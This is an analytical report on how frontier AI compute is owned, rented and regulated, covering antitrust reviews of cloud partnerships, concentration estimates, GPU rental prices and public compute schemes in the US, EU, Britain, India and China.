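Authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union examining AI partnerships have asked whether an investment gives a cloud company control over a developer, and whether customers can realistically change cloud providers.

| Authority | AI partnerships | Cloud switching |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2025 report by Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff identified risks but did not find that any company had broken the law | A wider FTC investigation of Microsoft, which the press first reported in 2024, covers its cloud business |
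| Britain | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that it could not review the Amazon, Google and Microsoft partnerships as mergers | A 2025 decision found that competition was not working well and recommended further investigations of Amazon and Microsoft |
| European Union | The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not gained lasting control of OpenAI | The Data Act bans switching charges from 12 January 2027 |

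The FTC report is the most relevant to bargaining power. Its staff used compulsory information requests to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had gained rights to shares or revenue, and some consultation and control rights. The developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' clouds. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, give the cloud companies sensitive information and affect other developers' access to compute. Anthropic later described much the same concerns to its investors.

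The US Justice Department also considered forcing a supplier to sell its stake in an AI developer. In its case against Google's search monopoly, it first proposed that Google sell its AI investments, including its shares in Anthropic. The department dropped the idea in March 2025, after Anthropic objected that the sale would harm it. The proposal was meant to make Anthropic more independent, but it could have deprived the company of an important source of money.

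The CMA's reasons differed from case to case. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic was too small in Britain to qualify for review, and that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found that Microsoft did have material influence over OpenAI, but that this had not increased to actual control. These decisions mean only that British merger law did not apply, not that the partnerships were good for competition.

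The CMA's separate study of the cloud market, completed in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switch provider each year. The CMA attributed this partly to technical differences between clouds and the fees providers charge for moving data out. For a frontier developer, those fees are a minor obstacle compared with adapting code and finding enough chips.

The EU's Data Act has the same limits. It requires cloud companies to help customers switch and generally limits the notice period for switching to two months. But it lets a supplier charge an agreed penalty when a customer leaves a fixed-term contract early, so it would not release a company like Anthropic from its minimum payments. It also covers only customers in the EU, which excludes an American company renting a site in Tennessee. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's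 clouds should face the stricter rules of the Digital Markets Act, aiming to finish within about a year.

Merger rules do not fit SpaceX's deal with Anthropic well, since SpaceX gained its bargaining power through a rental contract rather than by buying shares. American law also generally lets a company choose its customers, even when it refuses a competitor. Courts have made a narrow exception for a monopolist that gives up a profitable arrangement only to harm a rival. SpaceX is far from having a monopoly in renting out AI chips, and it would have an ordinary business reason for taking back Colossus 1 if it did so to run Grok or to earn a higher rent.

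## Does rented capacity spread frontier AI or concentrate it?

Even a rental contract that is fair to both sides can leave most of the world's compute with a few developers. Whether renting concentrates AI depends partly on whether one looks at who owns the chips, who uses them, or who has the most capable models. When SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, the chips' owner did not change, but their user changed from one frontier lab to a larger one.

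### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing capacity, but the private sector's share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

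Chip use is less concentrated. The table gives Epoch AI's latest estimates for the five best-supplied developers and each one's share of the world total, assuming about 16 million H100e are running.

| Developer | H100e at the end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
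| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of a world total of about 16 million. That total is uncertain too, because data centres need time to install chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, and the 16 million figure assumes a three-month installation delay. With a six-month delay, only about 12 million would have been running. The five developers' share would then be 51% if their own usage stayed at 6.1 million, but a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%.

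The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download), and AI for images, biology and robotics. Renting is one reason use is more spread out than ownership. Google's parent company said about half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025, although this includes businesses' use of Google's own Gemini models.

### What happens if two developers outgrow everyone else

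Use could become much more concentrated within a few years. In Epoch AI's illustration, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world's capacity triples. Their share therefore grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

It doubles when (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ = 2, so the doubling time is:

t = ln 2 ÷ ln(4 ÷ 3) = 0.693 ÷ 0.288 ≈ 2.4 years

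After five years the share is 20% × 4.21, or 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. If the share started at 15%, the lower end of Epoch AI's estimate, it would reach 63%.

The growth looks less plausible given how many of the new chips the two developers would need. Each year, the world adds two H100e for every one it had at the start of the year, while the two developers add three for every one they had. Their share of the year's new compute must therefore be 1.5 times their share of the world's compute at the start of the year.

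| Year | Share at the start | Share of the year's new compute | Share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 27% |
| 2 | 27% | 40% | 36% |
| 3 | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| 4 | 47% | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 63% | 95% | 84% |
| 6 | 84% | 126% | Impossible |

By the fifth year, almost no computing capacity would be left for Google's and Meta's own labs, for the recommendation systems that earn those companies most of their money, or for anyone else. Owners would probably stop renting out so much long before then.

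Supply is the other limit, because once the two developers use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, even as chips become cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring that spending to $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output.

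Financing does not seem to be limiting the growth of frontier compute yet. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, used Anthropic as a case study and argued that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop that growth. Revenue has grown quickly enough to pay for much of it. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at an annual rate of $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

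But Anthropic's compute costs are growing even faster than its revenue. They rose from about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year to 58% in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). If that continued, Anthropic would need more and more money from investors and lenders.

### How 2026 compares with the illustration

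So far, 2026 looks much like the first year of the illustration. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If capacity grew in line with spending, the two together would have grown by:

(1.19 × 4 + 1.74 × 3) ÷ (1.19 + 1.74) ≈ 3.4 times

Li estimates that world capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Emberson gives a faster average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The growth rates of 3.4-fold and 2.6-fold are both lower than those in the illustration, but the ratio between them is almost the same, at 1.31 compared with 1.33.

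Spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, however. GPU rents had risen by about 30% by May. If OpenAI and Anthropic had paid 30% more for all their compute, 3.4 times the money would have bought only 2.6 times as much, and their share would not have grown. They probably got more than that, because they rent much of their compute under long contracts signed earlier, and because new chips have historically offered about 30% more computing power for the money each year.

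A separate estimate also suggests that their share is rising. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip industry tracker SemiAnalysis, said in an August interview that about a third of the compute coming online this year was for the two companies (*Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, 2026). That is close to the 30% the illustration requires in the first year.

Patel expects the concentration to happen slightly faster than in Epoch AI's illustration, where the two developers pass 50% in early 2029. The two companies would take half of all new compute by the end of 2027, according to a summary of the forecast in 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. The industry would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, and each new generation of chips would do three to five times as much work per watt. Older chips would soon provide only a small share of total compute,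 so control of the newest ones would matter most.

The supply of chips is also growing quickly, which could leave more for others. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s, twice the previous quarter's total. That is more computing power than OpenAI's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. But Anthropic has reserved a large amount of TPU capacity, so many of these chips may end up serving one of the two leaders.

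### How renting helps new developers

A new developer that rents doesn't need to find land, power or construction workers. Reflection AI was barely two years old when the press reported its contract with SpaceX on 22 June 2026, and the contract began on 1 July. Even SpaceX, which is known for building quickly, needed about six months to get the first 200 megawatts running at Colossus 2.

Reflection's $150 million a month would rent about 39,000 GPUs at the price per chip in Anthropic's June contract, or about 18,000 at Google's. If each GPU is 2.5 times as fast as an H100, together they match 45,000 to 98,000 H100s. A 90-day training run on all of them at 40% of peak speed would perform between 1.4 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

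Even the lower compute figure is more than three times what Meta used to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. According to Our World in Data, the largest known training run is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Reflection could therefore attempt a run between a seventh and a third of that size without owning a data centre.

However, a frontier developer needs computing capacity for experiments and inference as well as training. Reflection would have to fit all three onto the same chips, while OpenAI can run them at once on separate clusters. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates Reflection's total capacity at 0.08–0.12 gigawatts, including a second contract. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. Reflection would then have only about 2% of either company's capacity.

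Other new laboratories are also far behind, as far as anyone can tell from what they have disclosed.

| Laboratory | Known supplier or partner | FutureSearch's estimate or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | SpaceX | 0.08–0.12 gigawatts now |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Nvidia | 0.7 gigawatts at the end of 2028 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Not stated | 0.11 gigawatts at the end of 2028 |
| Safe Superintelligence | Google | The company has published no capacity figures |
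| Discovery Loop | Google | The company has published no capacity figures |
| AMI Labs | Not stated | The company has published no capacity figures |

The forecast for Thinking Machines depends mostly on its plan with Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's next-generation chips. FutureSearch expects financing and construction to delay some of that installation. OpenAI forecasts that it will have at least 10 gigawatts in 2027, so Thinking Machines would have at most 7% of that amount in 2028.

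The suppliers' motives help explain why new laboratories can get compute. Nvidia, which makes the chips that Reflection rents, invested about $800 million in the company, according to Constantin. Nvidia probably benefits from having many developers that need its GPUs, since Google and Amazon are promoting their own chips. Google has invested in Discovery Loop and is also its cloud partner. These deals add competitors, but the newcomers start out dependent on a supplier that already has great power over the market.

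Renting can also put poorly used chips, such as those in SpaceX's fleet, to work. Colossus 1 could have supplied three to six companies the size of Reflection, but SpaceX rented the whole site to a single tenant that already had more compute than SpaceX's own lab.

### How the largest tenants crowd out others

Anthropic could rent Colossus 1 because it could afford to. According to Patel, compute costs a developer about $10–15 million per megawatt a year, and Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from a megawatt. At that revenue, if its rent doubled from $12.5 million to $25 million per megawatt, Anthropic would still have $25 million left.

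A new laboratory pays rent out of its investors' money. Suppose it has raised $2 billion and rents 100 megawatts at $12.5 million per megawatt a year. If it spends nothing on staff, the money lasts about 19 months, or less than 10 if rents double. An established tenant would face the same increase, but only the new laboratory would have to shrink.

The leaders also reserve capacity years ahead. Anthropic signed for at least 14.8 gigawatts in eleven months, for up to $517 billion, according to 龙's September report, *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. These deals include six-year contracts with the neoclouds Lambda and Nscale. OpenAI plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. A new laboratory can rarely make commitments this large, because its lenders and suppliers cannot be sure it will exist in six years.

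But not all of this capacity would otherwise have gone to smaller developers. Much of it does not exist yet, and some neoclouds can borrow to build it only because Anthropic has promised to rent it. Reservations crowd out other developers when inputs such as chips, power connections and equipment are already scarce, because a site built for Anthropic then uses chips that another site would have received.

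Rental prices suggest that compute has become scarcer. The table's prices come from different kinds of contracts, so differences between rows do not measure a trend exactly.

| Date | Chip | Kind of price | Dollars per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | H100 | One-year rental | About 3 |
| 2024 | H100 | One-year rental | Slightly above 2 |
| August 2025 | H100 | Three-year rental | 1.30 |
| October 2026 | H100 | Index of actual neocloud deals | 2.74 |
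| October 2026 | H100 | Median advertised price | 3.53 |
| November 2026 | B200 | Market estimate | 9.52 |
| November 2026 | B300 | Market estimate | 10.85 |

The prices up to 2025 come from Epoch AI's documentation. Both October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), and the figures for the Blackwell B200 and B300 chips come from its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

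An H100 should get cheaper to rent as it ages and faster chips appear, and until 2025 it did. The 2026 price increase is therefore stronger evidence of a shortage than its size suggests. The newest chips also cost more per unit of computation. If a B200 counts as 2.3 H100e, its price is about $4.14 per H100e-hour, roughly 50% more than the price in actual H100 deals. Renting old chips can save a small developer money, but makes it harder to train a competitive model.

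The price increases affect small users first. The neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPU models by 17–21% from 1 October, according to *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026). On-demand customers rent by the hour without a long commitment, so they pay the new rate immediately, while a tenant with a fixed price until 2033 does not.

Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the rise in rents during early 2026, though fast-growing demand for open-weight models may also have contributed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to produce AI output grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) found that even record spending by the hyperscalers was not buying enough compute to meet demand. With demand so far ahead of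 supply, rents would have risen even if the buyers had been many medium-sized developers.

Waiting times are harder to measure, but some contracts give an idea of them. Google agreed in June to rent chips from SpaceX that would arrive in October. Anthropic ordered 2 gigawatts of AMD chips in July and expects the first half between January and June 2027. Reflection's capacity was due within days of news of its contract, so a newcomer doesn't always wait longer than a large company. But Reflection needed far fewer chips, and SpaceX already had them.

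### How the same lease can spread and concentrate compute

A single lease can make compute less concentrated among the laboratories of companies that own chips while making it more concentrated among all developers. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage shares. The index is 50² + 50² = 5,000 for two equal firms and 10,000 for a monopoly.

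The table starts from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 and changes one thing at a time. The three owners' laboratories are DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI. The figure for Reflection AI is the middle of the range calculated above, and the transfer from Google to OpenAI is hypothetical.

| Change | Index for the three owners' laboratories | Index for all developers in the example |
|---|---|---|
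| None | 3,800 | 2,220 |
| Google moves 300,000 H100e from DeepMind to OpenAI | 3,600 | 2,290 |
| SpaceX moves Colossus 1's 276,000 H100e to Anthropic | 4,240 | 2,340 |
| SpaceX moves 70,000 H100e to Reflection AI | 3,890 | 2,200 |

When Google rents to OpenAI, the largest of the three owners' laboratories has less compute, so the three are more equal. But the largest developer has more, so the index for developers rises. The lease of Colossus 1 raises both indexes, because SpaceXAI was already the smallest laboratory and Anthropic was almost twice its size. Only the lease to Reflection makes compute less concentrated among developers. Chip ownership is the same in every row.

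Renting therefore tends to spread compute when the tenant is smaller than the laboratory that gives it up, and to concentrate it when the tenant is larger. SpaceX has done both in the same year, but under the June terms Anthropic was paying it more than eight times as much as Reflection was.

The index treats all capacity as equally useful to its holder. If SpaceX's lab was getting little benefit from Colossus 1, the lab lost less than the table suggests, while Anthropic may have gained more.

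### Does more compute lead to better models?

Concentrated compute matters most if it also concentrates the ability to build the best models. It appears to, though the data are incomplete. According to Our World in Data, the seven largest known training runs all belong to OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI), Meta or Google. Anthropic makes some of the best models but is not on the list, and about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute figure.

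Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on Epoch AI's capabilities index in November. At the end of 2025, OpenAI ranked first by compute and Anthropic third. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, but in May Epoch AI judged it to be behind both companies in agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself.

Meta is a clearer case of a well-supplied developer that fell behind. In late 2024 it built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train frontier models, and by the end of 2025 its frontier lab had computing capacity equivalent to about 1 million H100s, not far below Anthropic's. In 2025 it also spent about $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and hired many researchers from rivals. Yet in May 2026 Epoch AI still described Meta as trying to catch up. SpaceX's lab matched one OpenAI model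 with Grok 4.6, but Musk has admitted that the lab is falling behind.

Commercial success can also bring a developer more compute. Anthropic had about 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, roughly half as many as OpenAI. Its revenue then grew from $1 billion to $9 billion a year during 2025, and its compute grew nearly sixfold. Good models brought in customers, whose payments helped Anthropic rent more chips. A rental market speeds up this process by letting a successful developer turn revenue into compute within months, so one success can grow into a large lead.

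Developers of open-weight models seem able to stay close to the frontier with a small share of the world's compute. In May, Epoch AI judged that models such as those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were not far behind in quality. Yet all Chinese companies together owned only about 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, less than OpenAI alone used. Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, so their disadvantage is smaller than these figures imply.

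The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, if compute alone determined quality, a developer that trained with half the leader's compute would be roughly six months behind, and one with a tenth would be roughly 19 months behind. A developer that stays closer than that must be making up the difference in other ways, such as copying published methods or learning from the leaders' models.

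Released models also let people use AI they could never afford to train. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the 16 H100s needed to hold a 1-trillion-parameter model cost about $44 an hour. Anyone who can pay that can run the model, although serving many users at once takes more chips. But this access lasts only as long as some developer can rent or buy enough compute to train the next open model and is willing to release it.

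## Can public and pooled clusters give smaller developers and universities access?

A university group or small company that cannot afford to rent a large cluster can apply for time on a publicly funded one. The main schemes are the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the European Union's AI factories, Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) and India's subsidised GPU scheme.

### What the schemes offer now

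The table covers only machines that already work or that suppliers have already offered.

| Scheme | Capacity | Who may apply | Typical allocation | Wait | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US NAIRR | No machine of its own, but a share of federal supercomputers and donated cloud time | US researchers and educators | Depends on the provider | Monthly allocation rounds | Free |
| EU AI factories | Existing supercomputers, the largest being JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | Companies and researchers in participating countries | 5,000–50,000 GPU-hours for start-ups, 20,000–90,000 for research | 2 working days to a month after a deadline | Free for small AI companies and most public research |
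| Britain's AIRR | Isambard-AI, with 5,448 GH200s, and Zenith | UK researchers and companies | 10,000 GPU-hours | About a month | Free, but companies must fund part of the project |
| India's scheme | More than 38,000 GPUs offered by private companies | Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies | From a few GPUs to several thousand | Depends on approval and on the supplier | About 65 rupees (roughly $0.75) per GPU-hour |

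A GH200 combines a conventional processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100, so Isambard-AI has the computing capacity of roughly 5,400 H100s. OpenAI had about 320 times that capacity at the end of 2025.

Britain's standard award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cost about $27,000 at October's index price for H100s. Applicants must use it within three months, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a guide from UKRI, the national research funder. If UKRI receives too many good applications, it uses a partial lottery that favours first-time users.

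British companies also have to spend their own money. A small company doing industrial research can receive compute worth up to 70% of its project's cost, so it must contribute at least £30,000 for every £70,000 of compute. A large company developing a product can receive at most 25%, so it must contribute at least £75,000 for every £25,000.

Larger British awards are less frequent. *AI open access call* (2026) offered 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours per project, from a total of 8 million. That would fund 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest. Applications closed on 17 July, and projects could start from 24 August. Start-ups can also get up to 1 million GPU-hours through the UK Sovereign AI Fund.

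In Europe, start-ups get faster and larger awards than universities. *Get access*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre IT4Innovations, lists decisions within two to ten working days for companies and a month for research projects. Research deadlines are about two months apart, so an academic who just misses one may wait three months for a decision. Academics can apply for more computing time through the older scientific routes, but these applications take four to six months to review, according to *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a presentation by the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU.

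Start-ups can ask for more than 50,000 GPU-hours. The published maximum on Spain's MareNostrum 5 is about 4.6 million, but the machine's monthly limit of 339,000 allows only 4.1 million over a year, the longest period available. According to a copy of the call on the grants website Granted, MareNostrum 5 and Finland's LUMI-G have stopped taking new projects because of "exceptionally high demand".

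NAIRR depends on what its partners contribute. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026) describes it as a federation of federal supercomputers, cloud credits, datasets and models. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). Combining their resources gives researchers a choice of machines. However, a company that needs its chips for paying customers could reduce its contribution.

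India also relies on private suppliers, but it pays them. Companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks own the GPUs, and the government covers up to 40% of the rent for eligible users. Suppliers have offered 38,000 GPUs, but fewer may be available on a given day. The average price of 65 rupees is about a quarter of October's H100 index, although that average includes cheaper chips.

### What governments have only announced

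Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Britain plans to make AIRR 20 times as large by 2030 and has promised more than £1 billion for it. As part of this expansion, Zenith, an AMD-based machine at Cambridge, replaced the older Dawn on the standard route in October 2026. The government had put £36 million into making the Cambridge centre six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026).

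The EU has selected 19 AI factories, but in January EuroHPC JU (2026) listed ten that were waiting for new systems, including sites in Stuttgart and Poznań. It expects the full programme to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold.

The much larger "gigafactories" are still at the bidding stage. The EU wants up to seven, and EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) expects them to start work within 18 months of selection in early 2027. One group of bidders has since received an extension to February 2027, so few sites are likely to open before the second half of 2028.

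EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets the official minimum size of a gigafactory at three to four times as many advanced chips as the most powerful AI factories have now. The largest AI factories should eventually have about 25,000 chips each, which would put a gigafactory at 75,000–100,000. News reports often give the minimum as 100,000.

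In the United States, NAIRR began as a pilot in 2024 and became permanent in September 2026, with $35 million over five years for an operations centre in San Diego. Its future is now more secure, but according to Grantexec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award pays for running the service and not for research or new machines.

### What one large allocation can do

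Britain's largest award is 1.4 million GPU-hours. If the chips run at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the total calculation is:

1.4 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the largest known training run, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 470 times as many. Even if one project had all of Isambard-AI, a run of that size would take about 14 years. The same assumptions give these results for other awards:

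| Award | GPU-hours | Operations | Share of GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard British award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 0.0015% |
| Largest European AI research award | 90,000 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 0.014% |
| Largest British award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.2% |
| A year at MareNostrum 5's monthly limit | 4.1 million | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 0.6% |
| India's award to Sarvam AI | 17.9 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.7% |

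The last row assumes that Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, had full use of the 4,096 H100s that India assigned to it for six months. The award is by far the largest in the table and about two thirds of what Meta used to train Llama 3 405B. India could make such a large award because it concentrated much of its early budget on a few developers of Indian language models.

These awards are large enough for a good deal of useful work. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. In theory, the largest British award could train almost three such models. One is a safer estimate, because Meta reported using 1.46 million H100-hours for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

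Adapting an existing open model takes far less computing time than training one from scratch. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 1 billion tokens takes about 300 GPU-hours at the same efficiency, so the standard British award would cover more than 30 attempts. With the same award, a group could evaluate an open model with 1 trillion parameters by running it on 16 chips for 26 days.

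Safety researchers can use the same awards to study a model's internal calculations or test whether further training removes its safeguards. They need a model whose parameters they can inspect and change, which rules out OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. They cannot train a frontier-sized model to see whether a problem appears only at that scale.

### New York's Empire AI

Universities can also buy a machine together. Empire AI is a consortium of universities and research institutes in New York State, including Columbia, Cornell, New York University and the state and city university systems. It started in 2024 with more than $400 million. The state promised up to $275 million of that, and the members and private donors promised the rest. Later funding raised the total above $500 million.

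The consortium's machines are at the University at Buffalo. Alpha has 96 H100s, and Beta was designed with 288 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 720 H100s. Members select projects from their own researchers, and scheduling software divides computing time among them. If ten members used both machines equally, each would have the equivalent of about 80 H100s all year. A member whose researchers need more for a short time can use hours that others leave unused, which is an advantage over ten separate clusters of 80.

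Each job runs entirely in Buffalo, so the links between campuses do not slow training, but they do limit how quickly researchers can send their data there. Sending 100 terabytes takes about 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second, or just over two hours at 100. Joining clusters on each campus into one training machine would be much harder, as Rao's tests on an academic network showed.

### China's national computing network

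China is trying something more ambitious, a network that would let customers anywhere use spare capacity in data centres across the country. It grew out of "East Data, West Computing", a 2022 programme that encouraged companies to build in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. The programme has eight national hubs.

A government plan from December 2023 set delay targets of 1 millisecond within a city, 5 within a region and 20 between national hubs, to be met first in demonstration areas by the end of 2025. Light travels 4,000 km through fibre in 20 milliseconds, so the last target is close to the physical limit for the longest routes. A chatbot's user would not notice a 20-millisecond delay. It would matter for a training job that exchanged many small messages between hubs, but not for one that ran entirely at a single hub.

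The network is partly a response to overbuilding. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of the new data centres were using only 20–30% of their capacity, and that the government wanted to connect them so they could sell the surplus. The government aimed to have common standards for connecting public computing centres by 2028. Demand for AI has grown quickly since then, so less capacity may now be idle.

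Idle chips are hard to pool because Chinese data centres use several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Huawei's Ascend and other domestic designs. Suppose ten sites have 10,000 idle chips in total, split evenly across the sites and among three chip families. A developer whose code runs on only one family could use about 330 chips at each site. That is enough for many experiments and for inference, but a large training run would need either more chips in one place or training methods that require less communication between sites, which researchers have so far tested only on much smaller models.

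The best-documented results come from a related research network, the Future Network Test Facility. In one test it moved 72 terabytes of radio telescope data in 1.6 hours, compared with an estimated 699 days over the ordinary internet. The test speed works out to 100 gigabits per second, which is normal for a dedicated research link. The internet estimate works out to less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections, so the comparison exaggerates the gain.

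The project's director also said that distant computing centres joined by the network could reach 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. Nvidia's similar result over 1,000 km makes this plausible, but the efficiency would depend on the job and the links. Neither result measures access for small developers, which several Chinese cities address separately with vouchers that pay part of a start-up's computing bill.

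### Who controls a model trained by a pool?

Owners of spare GPUs rent them out by the hour on commercial marketplaces such as Vast.ai. The customer keeps whatever it trains, and the owner gets only the rent. These rentals can make small jobs cheaper, but they do not create a large, well-connected cluster.

In volunteer training runs, many people contribute to one model. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has Agora's full model, because each machine holds only one group of layers. That is true of an outside contributor with one machine, but Pluralis ran machines in all seven groups and hosted the service that saved checkpoints, so it could presumably have assembled the whole model.

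Pluralis wants later versions to prevent anyone from extracting the model's parameters from a machine. Contributors could then share the income from the model, because nobody could use it without the network. However, they could not download the model and adapt it privately, as people can with an open-weight one. Pluralis also controls the single program that admits machines, so contributors would need some say over that program to own the model in practice.

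Prime Intellect, another company that organises shared training, chose to publish its models instead. About 30 contributors supplied computing for INTELLECT-1, which anyone can use. The company trained its largest model, INTELLECT-3, on ordinary rented capacity, using 512 H200s in one cluster. That model, released in November 2025, has 106 billion parameters and was built from an existing open model.

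Pools do not give participants frontier capability. Agora's run used only about twice as many operations as the standard British award can provide, and the largest award provides 65 times as many as Agora used. A university that qualifies can train a model of that size much more easily by applying for public compute. Pools are more useful to people who do not qualify, or who want to train a model without needing approval from a government or company.

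### Do public schemes mainly help chip makers and clouds?

Much of the money for public compute goes to the companies that already dominate the market. Isambard-AI and JUPITER use Nvidia chips, and Zenith uses AMD's. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*. Consortia may reserve some purchases for European start-ups, but *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the chips will still come from America.

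Cloud companies could also benefit. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from the European think tank Open Future, points out that the rules let hyperscalers become a gigafactory's main early customers. Their services there do not have to meet all the conditions meant to keep the site under European control. The German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked the EU to exclude consortia dominated by non-European cloud companies.

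The EU reasons that European demand may not fill such large sites at first, and private investors will not pay for empty ones. It also requires bidders with a few large customers to explain how they will attract more European users. This approach to financing is reasonable, but small developers might still get only the hours that governments buy for them.

Those purchases limit the public's risk because the EU will pay for computing time once a site works, instead of paying for construction. Its commitment cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, or €680 million on equipment costing €4 billion. Member states must at least match the EU's commitment.

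The same design makes most of the money uncertain. The headline figure for the gigafactories is €30 billion, but the EU has committed only €1 billion so far, plus at least as much from member states. Another €4 billion depends on the next EU budget.

The other common criticism is that public schemes are too small to matter. Britain plans to expand its public capacity 20-fold in five years, or about 1.8-fold a year, which is the rate at which Epoch AI found that public clusters had been growing worldwide. Private clusters have grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that rate they would be about 143 times as large after five years. Britain could therefore meet its target while its public capacity, relative to private clusters, fell to about a seventh of its present level.

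The gigafactories would narrow the gap more. Seven sites, each with 75,000–100,000 chips that are 2.5 times as fast as an H100, would have 1.3–1.75 million H100e. That is close to the size of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, but the gigafactories would reach it about three years later and divide the capacity among thousands of users.

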